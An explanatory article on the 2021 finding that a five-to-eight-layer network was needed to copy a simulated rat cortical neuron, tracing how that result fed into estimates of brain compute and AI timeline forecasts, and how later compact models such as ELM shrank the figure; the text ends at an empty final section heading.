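# The 2021 finding that copying one cortical neuron takes a deep network, and its use in estimates of brain computing power

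## The experiment: training a deep network to copy one simulated neuron

In August 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reported that an artificial neural network needed five to eight layers to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, how one simulated neuron from a rat's cortex turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a single hidden layer was enough. Their paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, appeared in *Neuron*, and AI forecasters soon took it up. Some of their forecasts start from an estimate of how much computing the brain does. If matching one neuron takes a whole network (about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021)), the brain may compute far more than those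 estimates assumed, and AI that matches it would need more hardware and arrive later.

### Neurons, biological and artificial

A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and all look much alike. Each spike travels down the cell's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and releases a chemical that opens receptors in the receiving cell's membrane, letting current flow. Excitatory synapses push the receiving cell's voltage up towards the threshold for firing a spike, while inhibitory synapses hold it down. The pyramidal neuron, a main cell type of the cortex, has thousands of synapses, most of them on branches called dendrites. Its input-output behaviour is the rule by which where and when spikes arrive determines its own spikes and voltage.

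The simplest neuron models leave out the dendritic branches. A point neuron adds up its inputs, regardless of where they arrive, and applies one threshold to the total. The integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron with a leak. Each input shifts the voltage slightly, that shift fades exponentially, and a spike resets the cell.

How a neuron sums its inputs depends on where they arrive on its dendrites. Voltage passes only weakly between distant branches, so inputs that land close together affect each other more than inputs that land far apart. NMDA receptors greatly strengthen this effect. AMPA receptors, which carry fast excitation, open when the neurotransmitter arrives and close within a few milliseconds, regardless of activity at nearby synapses. The current through an NMDA receptor lasts for tens of milliseconds and also depends on the local voltage. It is small while the membrane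 is at rest and grows as neighbouring synapses raise the voltage, and the added current raises the voltage further. Enough neighbouring inputs within tens of milliseconds can set off a local surge, called an NMDA spike, which the same inputs would not cause if they were scattered across the dendrites.

Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Units that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a deep network has several "hidden" layers between input and output. Training sets the network's parameters, most of which are weights. An algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The experiment used a temporal convolutional network (TCN), in which each layer applies learned filters to a sliding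 window of past input. The network's width is the number of filters, or channels, in each layer, and its history is how far back the window reaches.

### The simulated neuron and its training data

Because nobody can record every input and output of a living neuron, the team copied a computer model of one. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay warned in Quanta Magazine that the work therefore compares a model to a model. The neuron model is good by the field's standards. Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, built it for the large pyramidal cells of the cortex's fifth layer and set the density of its ion channels using recordings from the cell bodies and dendrites of adult rats. It reproduces both ordinary spikes and the slower calcium spikes that arise high in the dendritic tree.

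The details of the experiment are in Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), which reprints the *Neuron* paper with its methods and supplement. The model divides the dendritic tree into 639 compartments. Each received one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for 1,278 input channels. The total input matched that of about 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second.

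Each synapse received random spikes at a rate that changed over time. The team varied the timescale of those changes from 10 milliseconds to one second so that the data would cover many different conditions. The simulated neuron fired about once a second on average, and the team simulated more than 200 hours of its activity.

The team then divided time into 1 ms bins. For each bin, the network's input was a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for every synapse and a column for every past millisecond in the window. The network predicted the probability that the neuron would spike in that bin and the voltage at the cell body. Training penalised errors in both. All the reported scores come from simulations that were not used in training.

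### From one hidden unit to seven layers

The team first showed that the method can find a simple solution when one exists, by testing it on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a model whose rule is known. They simulated the neuron with 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory inputs and trained the smallest possible network on it, with one hidden unit and 80 ms of input history. The network predicted the neuron's spikes with an AUC of 0.9973, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its learned weights were positive for excitatory inputs and negative for inhibitory ones, although the data didn't label the inputs as either type. The weights were also smaller for earlier inputs, declining at the simulated neuron's leak rate.

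The team then trained networks to copy the full layer 5 cell, including its NMDA currents. None of the wide or deep fully connected networks they tried gave a good fit. London told Quanta Magazine that they "tried many, many architectures" and that most did not work. The first network to succeed was a TCN with seven layers of 128 channels and 153 ms of history. Its AUC was 0.9911, and it explained 94.6% of the voltage variance. Beniaguev had expected three or four layers. Seven layers of 128 channels make 896 units, which is roughly where the figure of 1,000 artificial neurons comes from.

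To find out what made the cell so hard to copy, they then took the NMDA currents out and left its dendrites and other channels intact. They raised the rate of the AMPA inputs to keep the output near one spike a second. One hidden unit, enough for the integrate-and-fire neuron, was still too few. A single hidden layer of 128 units with 43 ms of history sufficed, at an AUC of 0.9913, and it accounted for 95.0% of the variance in voltage. On the cell with NMDA currents the same one-layer design scored only 0.9769. That so simple a network worked surprised the authors, since the cell still had its full tree and still fired the occasional calcium spike. (Simple here means shallow. With 1,278 inputs and 43 time steps feeding each of 128 units, that one layer holds about seven million weights.)

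In a March 2020 preprint with the same title, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) reported that copying the full cell required seven layers. The range of five to eight layers first appeared in the published version.

### What the AUC measures, and where "five to eight" came from

The network's AUC of 0.99 means that it has a 99% chance of ranking a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one. Quanta Magazine wrongly described this as 99% accuracy. Accuracy would be a useless measure here because the neuron is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a program that always answered "no spike" would be 99.9% accurate, with an AUC of 0.5.

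At an AUC of 0.9911, about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds in an average second rank above the typical spike. To convert the network's output into spikes, the team set a threshold that wrongly marks 0.2% of silent milliseconds as spikes, or about two false spikes a second for a cell that fires about once a second. This makes the copy look worse than it is, because a predicted spike that comes 1 ms late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The team therefore also measured how tightly the predicted spikes cluster around the true ones. The spread was 3.1 ms for the best seven-layer network and 7.7 ms for the best one-layer network.

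To find out how much depth the cell needs, the researchers trained 137 networks, 62 on the cell without NMDA currents and 75 on the cell with them, varying the networks' depth, width and length of input history. Each network took between two days and two weeks to train on a cluster of graphics processors. The researchers counted a network as a good approximation if its AUC was above 0.9910. "Five to eight layers" means only that the networks that passed this threshold on the cell with NMDA currents had that many layers. The supplement lists how the best network at several depths performed on inputs like those in training and on a second set deliberately unlike them. The table's count of outranking milliseconds is calculated from the AUC.

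| Layers | AUC, familiar inputs | Silent ms per second ranked above the typical spike | Voltage variance explained | AUC, unfamiliar inputs | Voltage variance explained, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9791 | 20.9 | 91.9% | 0.8786 | 56.7% |
| 2 | 0.9877 | 12.3 | 94.3% | 0.9364 | 75.3% |
| 3 | 0.9893 | 10.7 | 94.4% | 0.9687 | 87.4% |
| 5 | 0.9913 | 8.7 | 95.2% | 0.9651 | 90.1% |
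| 7 | 0.9917 | 8.3 | 95.3% | 0.9814 | 94.2% |

Beniaguev and his co-authors remark that the precise details vary with the pass mark while the overall trend stays the same. They are right that the trend holds, since deeper networks do better on this cell and the cell without NMDA currents needs a much simpler network. But the figure of five layers depends on the pass mark. The three-layer network would have passed at 0.9890, making the headline "three or more", while even the five-layer network would have failed at 0.9915. They picked 0.9910 as "good enough", just under the score of the network they already had, and did not derive it from anything a brain circuit needs.

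A network's accuracy also depends on the random weights it starts training with. The paper's error bars leave out this variation because retraining each design from different starting weights would have taken too much computing. The same laboratory later trained three copies of each network on a set of other simulated cells, and the copies differed by up to 0.001 in AUC. The five-layer network had passed the threshold by only 0.0003. London said in 2021 that he was not sure five to eight layers was the final number.

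Tests on unfamiliar inputs provide better evidence for depth. Without retraining the networks, the team activated synapses only in selected clusters of the dendritic tree, made input rates rise and fall together, removed inhibition, or combined these changes. The voltage variance explained by the one-layer network dropped from 91.9% to 56.7%, while the seven-layer network's performance barely declined. This suggests that the shallow network had matched the statistics of its training data more than the cell, and that the deep one had learned something closer to the cell's rule. Still, performance did not improve steadily with depth, as the three-layer network predicted spikes slightly better than the five-layer one.

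The authors call their network's size an upper bound, because they searched only two families of architecture and training may miss a smaller solution. In the published version, they add that the bound may be "relatively tight", arguing that their method would have found a simple rule if there were one. The integrate-and-fire test only partly supports this. It shows that the method finds the small network for a simple neuron, but not that it finds the smallest one for a complicated neuron, and later researchers did find smaller ones.

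Despite its size, the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied, which has to solve thousands of coupled differential equations. Part of the gain comes from running on graphics processors, and the study did not systematically compare the network's speed with the simulation's. The speed-up is relative to a very slow program, so it does not show how many operations per second the network needs.

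### Where in the cell the depth comes from

How hard the neuron is to copy depends on where its synapses are, as well as on its NMDA receptors. In one set of tests, the team first placed synapses across the whole dendritic tree, then everywhere except the tuft at the top, then only on the basal dendrites around the cell body, and finally only on the parts of those dendrites nearest the cell body. A network of fixed size copied the cell better at each step. Removing the synapses from the tuft made a large difference by itself.

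A further test varied where the NMDA synapses were placed on the basal dendrites. The cell was harder to copy when they were only on the parts far from the cell body than when they were only on the near parts, where it was about as easy to copy as a cell with AMPA synapses alone. The receptors seem to need each branch to build up its own voltage, which can happen far from the cell body, while branches near it share much the same voltage. Even a small NMDA current made the cell noticeably harder to copy, and increasing the current made it harder still, but by less and less.

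The learned weights support the same conclusion. Without NMDA currents, the networks assigned weights close to zero to synapses on the tuft, so those inputs carried almost no information about when the cell would fire. With NMDA currents, the tuft inputs affected the networks' predictions, and their filters were broad in time, so the exact moment of an input there seems to matter less than it does near the cell body.

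A network with one hidden layer of four units was enough to copy a single dendritic branch. The team took a model of a mouse pyramidal cell from layer 2/3, put nine NMDA synapses along one basal dendrite and trained the network on the resulting voltage at the cell body. One unit summed recent input close to the cell body, and another summed recent input far from it. A third responded to inputs that ran in sequence from the tip inwards. The fourth combined a long build-up at the tip with a precisely timed input near the base. Although trained only on random input, the network also predicted the response to all nine synapses firing in a set order. The correlation between predicted and simulated peak voltage was 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose.

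So one branch is close to a small set of pattern detectors, and the need for depth arises when many such branches, partly insulated from each other, feed one output. In 2003, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron as a two-layer network. They did not aim to predict individual spikes to the millisecond, and that requirement is part of the reason the 2021 network needs more layers.

### Human neurons against rat neurons

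The 2021 study simulated a rat neuron, but forecasters are interested in the human brain. The same laboratory compared human and rat neurons in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a December 2024 preprint by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues that *PNAS* published under a new title in July 2026. The 2021 study had looked for a network that fit a given cell. The later study instead trained a network of one fixed size, three layers of 128 channels, on 12 human and 12 rat simulated cells and measured how poorly it copied them. Its index is log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2, which gives 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

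The human cells had an average score of 0.3803 and the rat cells 0.2244. These scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network made roughly twice as many ranking errors on a human cell. Both the shape of the cells and their synapses contributed to the difference. The total area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the score. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not close. In the models, human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage and pass more current, and the score rose substantially only when both properties were present. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) add in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that, in a pair of layer 2/3 cells, the human one was harder to copy at every network depth tried. They also note that it is uncertain whether all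 human neurons produce NMDA spikes.

The university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), makes the bolder claim that a single human neuron has computational capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network. The data that the team released with the paper, *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, complicate that claim. Three-layer networks scored above 0.992 on all 24 cells, including the human ones. All of them would have passed the 2021 threshold, which no three-layer network passed on the original cell. One of the 24 is a rat layer 5 cell from Hay and colleagues, on which the three-layer network scored 0.997.

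The two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. The newer models have no active ion channels in their dendrites, partly because measurements for human dendrites are lacking (Dolan, 2026, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*). Their synapse settings and test inputs also differ. The ranking of human above rat neurons seems fairly reliable, since it held when the network's depth was changed. But copying a neuron with a large dendritic tree and NMDA receptors does not always take five layers, and the comparison does not show how many layers a human neuron would need.

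## From one network to the whole brain and to AI timelines

Forecasters need to know how much computation a network takes to run, which they can't get from the number of layers alone. Joseph Carlsmith worked this out in a September 2020 report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, using the March 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues. The *Neuron* paper appeared almost a year later. Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He measured computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer, and in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second.

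### The cost of one copied neuron

The seven-layer network makes one prediction per millisecond and uses each weight once per prediction, in one multiplication and one addition, so the number of multiply-adds per millisecond equals the number of weights. Carlsmith took the filters to be 35 ms long. The first layer then has 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million weights, and the other six have 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million. He rounded the total up to 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s (a 2 followed by ten zeros). Beniaguev told him this looked about right. For 1e11 neurons, this gives 2e21 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

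Seven stacked filters of 35 ms would cover 239 ms, because the first covers 35 ms and each of the others adds 34 ms, but the published network had only 153 ms of history. If the filters are stacked without gaps, some of them must be shorter. This makes little difference to the total computation, which is about 1.6e10 FLOP/s with a 35 ms filter in the first layer and shorter filters above it, and about 1.2e10 FLOP/s with seven filters of equal length.

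The choice of network matters slightly more. A forum post, *Cortical neurons are well approximated by a deep neural network*, notes that performance was best at a width of 256 channels, not 128. Seven layers of that width, with Carlsmith's filters, would require 5e10 FLOP/s.

Depth adds surprisingly little to the whole-brain estimate. The one-layer network that copied the cell without NMDA currents has about 7.0 million weights, against 9.2 million for the seven-layer network. Carlsmith calls the one-layer network much smaller, which is true of its layers and units, but by his own method of counting it needs only a quarter less computation. Scaled up to a brain, it would still give 1.4e21 FLOP/s. Most of the computation comes from applying 128 long filters to 1,278 inputs every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. So the paper's main finding, that NMDA receptors make the neuron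 "deep", is not the main reason the whole-brain figure is so high.

The number of neurons counted changes the result more than any of this. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebral cortex. Most of the rest are granule cells in the cerebellum, which are tiny and have only a few short dendrites. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they need a network of this size. Counting the cortex alone gives about 3e20 FLOP/s, which is still high because it treats every cortical neuron as a large layer 5 pyramidal cell.

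### How far this lies from Carlsmith's own estimate

Carlsmith's preferred estimate starts from the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. He assumed that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so synapses receive a total of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes each second. If each spike arriving at a synapse requires one FLOP, the total is 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. If each requires 100, to allow for the changing shape of synaptic currents and for things he might have missed, the top of the range rises to 1e17 FLOP/s.

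He thought that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and 1e15 was also his median for a fairly brain-like model. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. The all-neuron figure of 2e21 is above that threshold, while the cortex-only figure is below it.

The table converts these numbers to per-neuron figures and hardware equivalents. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, ran at roughly 1e14 FLOP/s.

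| Estimate | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s in total | V100 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's median | 1e4 | 1e15 | 10 |
| Top of his preferred range | 1e6 | 1e17 | 1,000 |
| Copied neuron, cortex only | 2e10 | 3e20 | 3 million |
| Copied neuron, whole brain | 2e10 | 2e21 | 20 million |

Simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes about ten thousand FLOP/s. A million FLOP/s is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the ion currents behind each spike but has no dendrites. The deep network that copies a cortical neuron takes two million times the median budget.

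Carlsmith did allow for dendrites in his own range. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had suggested that a dendritic tree cannot perform more nonlinear operations than it has inputs, because it combines them branch by branch. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear operation, which he counts as 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten dendritic branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, raises this to 1,120. Even with one nonlinear operation per input, the total would rise only about elevenfold. Carlsmith notes that this argument assumes an estimate that already counts every synapse at every time step, while his own counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. Calculating hundreds of dendritic operations every millisecond could multiply that smaller estimate by 100 or 1,000. That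 would raise an estimate of 1e14 to as high as the top of his range, which is still far below 2e21.

The brain's energy supply gives a separate check. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so at 20 watts the brain can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If a useful operation erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace it, then matching the brain takes at most about 7e21 FLOP/s, and 2e21 is only just below that limit. The brain uses at most about 2e20 molecules of ATP, its fuel, per second, so at 2e21 FLOP/s each molecule would have to power ten FLOP. Paul Christiano, another adviser, was very confident that a brain instead needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much computing as one FLOP.

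Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a hard physical limit, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP at all. It is still good evidence against using the network's operation count as a measure of how much computing the neuron itself does. If Christiano is even roughly right, most of those 2e10 operations are needed only because a different kind of machine is imitating the cell.

Carlsmith called the preprint an "interesting example of positive evidence for very high FLOP/s estimates" but gave it little weight on its own. His reasons were that it was a single unpublished study, he knew of no similar results, its goal was very precise prediction, and a better search might find a smaller network. He also said the figure could be too low, since it leaves out learning and a real neuron may be more complicated than the simulated one. He separately estimated 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain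 by scaling up deep-network models of retinal cells, and he treated that as weak evidence too.

### How brain computing power becomes a date

Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when an affordable computer would match the brain's computing power. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra asked instead when anyone could afford to train transformative AI, which she associates with a rise in economic growth from about 3% to 30% a year. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that her method treats computing power as the main bottleneck. She estimates how many FLOP the training would take, then when that many will be affordable.

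Carlsmith says that Cotra's investigation draws on his analysis. Her draft, dated July 2020, cites his work as "Joe's report" before its publication that September, and her central figure for the brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, is the same as his median. Cotra's biological anchors work therefore relied on a report that had already considered the seven-layer result and set it aside as weak evidence.

Cotra's simplest anchor is a human lifetime. A person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. The brain would perform 1e24 FLOP in that time at 1e15 FLOP/s, or 2e30 FLOP at 2e21 FLOP/s. Cotra then multiplies her total by about 1,000, which gives 1e27 FLOP, or 2e33 with the higher brain figure. She does this partly because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. She estimates that GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading.

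She gives the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, however. Her three neural-network anchors together get 65%, and in those the brain estimate counts almost twice. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s and raise it to 1e16, on the assumption that human designs are less efficient than evolved ones. Call this F.
2. Divide F by about 30 to get the number of parameters, P, which comes to 3e14.
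3. Assume that the number of training examples grows as P to the power 0.8.
4. Multiply the number of examples by F and by the horizon, H, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to get one useful piece of feedback.

In symbols, training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8, where K is a constant fitted to existing models. A tenfold increase in F also makes P ten times larger, so training FLOP rises by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 60. Cotra rounds this to 100.

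The three neural-network anchors differ only in H, which ranges from seconds to years. The genome anchor keeps F but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, and the evolution anchor adds up the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formulas with 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median training FLOP, brain at 1e15 | Brain at 2e21 |
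|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e27 | 2e33 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 2e42 |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 6e39 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 7e45 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 2e49 |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | 1e41 |

(The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. The evolution figure stays put because it rests on tiny worms at about 10,000 FLOP/s each, and a rat's pyramidal cell is no reason to revise that.)

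The last column is implausible as it stands, because all three neural-network anchors now require more computation than the whole of evolution, and Cotra thought it about 90% likely that evolution's total, or less, would be enough. A forecaster who believed the 2e21 figure would have to move weight towards the anchors that require less computation. The lifetime anchor would also become more credible. Cotra gave it less weight partly because companies could already have afforded training runs not far below 1e27 FLOP, and none had produced transformative AI. That objection would not apply to a lifetime anchor of 2e33 FLOP. The higher brain figure therefore delays the forecast by less than simple substitution would.

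The length of the delay depends on how fast affordable computing grows. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra expected "effective compute" (the computing available for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a brain estimate ten times higher delays the neural-network anchors by about three years, and one 1,000 times higher delays them by about ten. Raising the estimate from 1e15 to 2e21 delays those anchors by about 20 years and the lifetime anchor by about 11. These are minimum delays, since spending on chips can't keep growing that fast for decades.

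### The revival in 2021

The result reached a much larger audience after the paper was published. On 2 September 2021, Quanta Magazine published an article that gave the figure of 1,000 artificial neurons. London warned in the article that this doesn't make a biological neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one.

Others in the article were already using the result to convert between network layers and real neurons. Timothy Lillicrap of DeepMind suggested that if a neuron is like a five-layer network, a 50-layer image classifier might be equivalent to ten real neurons. That compares only depth, but comparing computation gives an equally odd answer. Carlsmith cites about 1e10 FLOP for a 152-layer classifier to process one image, so running the copy of a single neuron for one second takes as much computation as recognising two images. It is hard to believe that one neuron does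 that much useful work, which is a reason to distrust the conversion.

Michael St Jules presented the argument to forecasters in a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*. He suggested that people who ignored the result might underestimate the computing power of animal brains by up to 1,000 times, and that correcting for it might lengthen AI timelines based on biological anchors. He soon added that Cotra's report already assumed biological neurons to be more powerful than artificial ones, and he stressed the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving's objections about whether the ratio measures anything useful. Later in the discussion, he thought a factor of ten was a more reasonable guess than 1,000.

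The factor of 1,000 compares numbers of neurons, but Carlsmith's and Cotra's estimates are based mainly on synapses, so multiplying them by 1,000 is a mistake. An artificial neuron with 1,278 inputs already needs 1,278 multiply-adds each time it runs, and Carlsmith's median already allows 10,000 FLOP/s for each biological neuron. The network that copies the neuron needs two million times that.

One commenter on the post noticed the problem and tried to correct the calculation. He guessed that the network had 100,000 parameters and used each once per millisecond, which gives 1e8 FLOP/s per neuron. He then multiplied by 1e11 neurons and got 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain, but the correct product is 1e19. The reply to him addressed other points but not the arithmetic.

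His guess at the number of parameters was also too low. With Carlsmith's filter lengths, the network has about 9.2 million parameters, and each parameter takes two operations. Correcting the guess multiplies the total by about 180, from 1e19 to 1.8e21, which is Carlsmith's figure. The lower estimate therefore differs from Carlsmith's only because of the two mistakes.

Those mistakes changed the conclusion. The commenter took 1e17 as a loose upper limit on what matching the brain would require, only ten times Cotra's central 1e16. He guessed that this limit would make transformative AI less likely within 15 years, and also less likely to take more than 30. An upper limit of 2e21 gives no reason to rule out late dates, because it excludes almost none of the large models that Cotra considered possible.

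### What has happened to the forecast since

Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the original forecast no longer plausible and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

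Progress was faster than forecast in either the original or Davidson's version. In 2025, John Crox checked their assumptions against data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the assumed 3.6-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which had become about three times as efficient each year, compared with an assumed improvement of about 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, and had assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She said at the time that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

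The brain estimate plays almost no part in this correction. Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor he considers most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's forecast. That doesn't confirm the 1e15 figure, because the data since 2020 only show how fast computing and algorithms improved. Nobody can test how much computing transformative AI needs until someone builds it. But the forecast has turned out too late, and a higher brain estimate would have made it even later.

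Faster growth also makes the brain estimate matter less. Five years of growth at 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold gives about 230 times more effective compute than Cotra expected. In her neural-network formula, that has the same effect as lowering the brain estimate about 20-fold. If growth continued at the measured rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by less than two years, and raising the estimate from 1e15 to 2e21 FLOP/s would move it by about 11 years instead of 20.

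## How much of the network's size belongs to the neuron

The seven-layer network may be large mostly because a temporal convolutional network is an inefficient way to represent what a neuron does. The estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s instead assumes that the network's size is a property of the neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that searching other architectures would probably turn up "more compact models", and they released their simulated data with the 2020 preprint so others could search. By 2023 their upper bound had turned out to be about a thousand times too high.

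### A smaller copy of the same cell

The smaller model is the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, which Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained on the released data. It works through the same steps every millisecond:

1. Each of the 1,278 inputs has a trace, a number that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades with a time constant of 5 ms. Excitatory spikes push it up and inhibitory spikes push it down.
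2. About 20 memory units each hold one number, which decays at its own learned rate. The time constants start out between 1 and 100 ms.
3. A small network with one hidden layer of 40 units takes in all the traces and the decayed memories, and computes a change for each memory unit.
4. The memory units add these changes, and weighted sums of the memories give the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

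A memory unit updates by the rule m_new = κ × m_old + λ(1 − κ) × Δm, where Δm is the change from step 3, λ is a fixed scaling factor, and κ is the share of the old value that survives each millisecond. A unit with a time constant of 25 ms keeps about 96% of its old value each millisecond.

This model passed the 2021 threshold, an AUC of 0.991, with 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the TCN. The TCN needs more mainly because it keeps no memory from one millisecond to the next. It reprocesses its whole window of past input every millisecond, so its filters need a separate weight for each past millisecond they cover. For example, the network that copied the integrate-and-fire neuron in the 2021 experiment, with 100 inputs and 80 ms of history, needed 8,000 input weights, mostly to trace out an exponential decay. A unit with memory can do the same with 100 weights and one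 decay rate.

Memory accounts for most of the saving. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network that uses learned gates to control what it remembers, passed with 266,000 parameters, about 38 times fewer than the TCN. The ELM neuron's simpler design saved another factor of five. Spieler and colleagues saved another factor of six or seven by using the cell's anatomy. In their Branch-ELM, 45 artificial branches each add up 100 weighted inputs from neighbouring synapses, with many inputs appearing on more than one branch. Only the 45 totals go into the small network. This version passed with 8,104 parameters, and one with fewer synapses and 15 memory units scored 0.9915 with 5,329.

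The Branch-ELM gets some help from the order of its inputs. Inputs that are next to each other in the data are usually neighbours on the dendrite, and accuracy fell when the researchers stopped using that order. The TCN had to learn the layout itself. But a real neuron's layout is part of its structure, so it seems fair to build it into the copy.

The simulated neuron still does more than a point neuron. Accurate copies needed between 10 and 20 memory units, some with time constants of at least 25 ms, and they got much worse without the hidden layer. A plain integrate-and-fire model with 1,280 parameters reached an AUC of only 0.9117 on the same data. At that score, about 88 silent milliseconds in every second are ranked as more likely to contain a spike than the typical millisecond that does, compared with eight or nine for the 5,329-parameter model. But describing the neuron's extra behavior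 takes about four times as many parameters as the integrate-and-fire model, not thousands of times as many.

The figure of "five to eight layers" also depends on the type of network. The ELM neuron replaces the TCN's stacked layers with repeated use of one hidden layer, feeding the result back into its memory every millisecond. The effect of a spike that arrived 50 ms ago may have gone through that layer 50 times.

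The comparison is incomplete because the small models were scored on the same kind of random input they trained on, while the best evidence in 2021 that depth was needed came from unfamiliar input. A compact model might do worse on unfamiliar input, or it might do better, since its structure is closer to the cell's.

Later work casts doubt on whether a neuron has a definite size. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) fitted ELM neurons of increasing size to the same simulated cell. The part of the voltage error that a bigger model can remove fell as a power law over two orders of magnitude in parameters, so each doubling in size cut that error by about the same proportion. There was no obvious point at which the copy was complete, which means the size assigned to a neuron depends on how much error is accepted.

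### What the smaller copy does to the brain estimate

Carlsmith's method of counting allows two FLOP per parameter per millisecond. The table applies it to each model.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer TCN | about 10 million | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
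| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |
| Integrate-and-fire (does not pass) | 1,280 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |

Replacing the TCN with the Branch-ELM cuts the brain estimate about 1,200-fold, from 2e21 to 1.6e18. At the growth rate Cotra assumed, the lower estimate would delay her neural-network anchors by about ten years instead of about 20.

The new figure is still 16 times 1e17, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range. The last row of the table shows that a brain made of point neurons, counted in the same way, also exceeds that range, so dendrites alone don't explain the gap. The method counts operations for every synapse in every millisecond, while Carlsmith counts them only for arriving spikes. In the simulated data, only about 16 spikes reach the cell per millisecond.

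Most of the Branch-ELM's synaptic work can also be counted Carlsmith's way. All its traces fade at the same rate, so a program can add each arriving spike to its branch's total and let the total fade. That takes under 100,000 additions a second. The small network must still run every millisecond, at about 3,400 multiply-adds each time, so each neuron needs roughly 7e6 FLOP/s in all. For the 16 billion neurons of the cortex, this gives 1.1e17 FLOP/s, almost exactly the top of Carlsmith's range. For all 1e11 neurons in the brain, including granule cells, it gives 7e17 FLOP/s.

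### How exact the copy has to be

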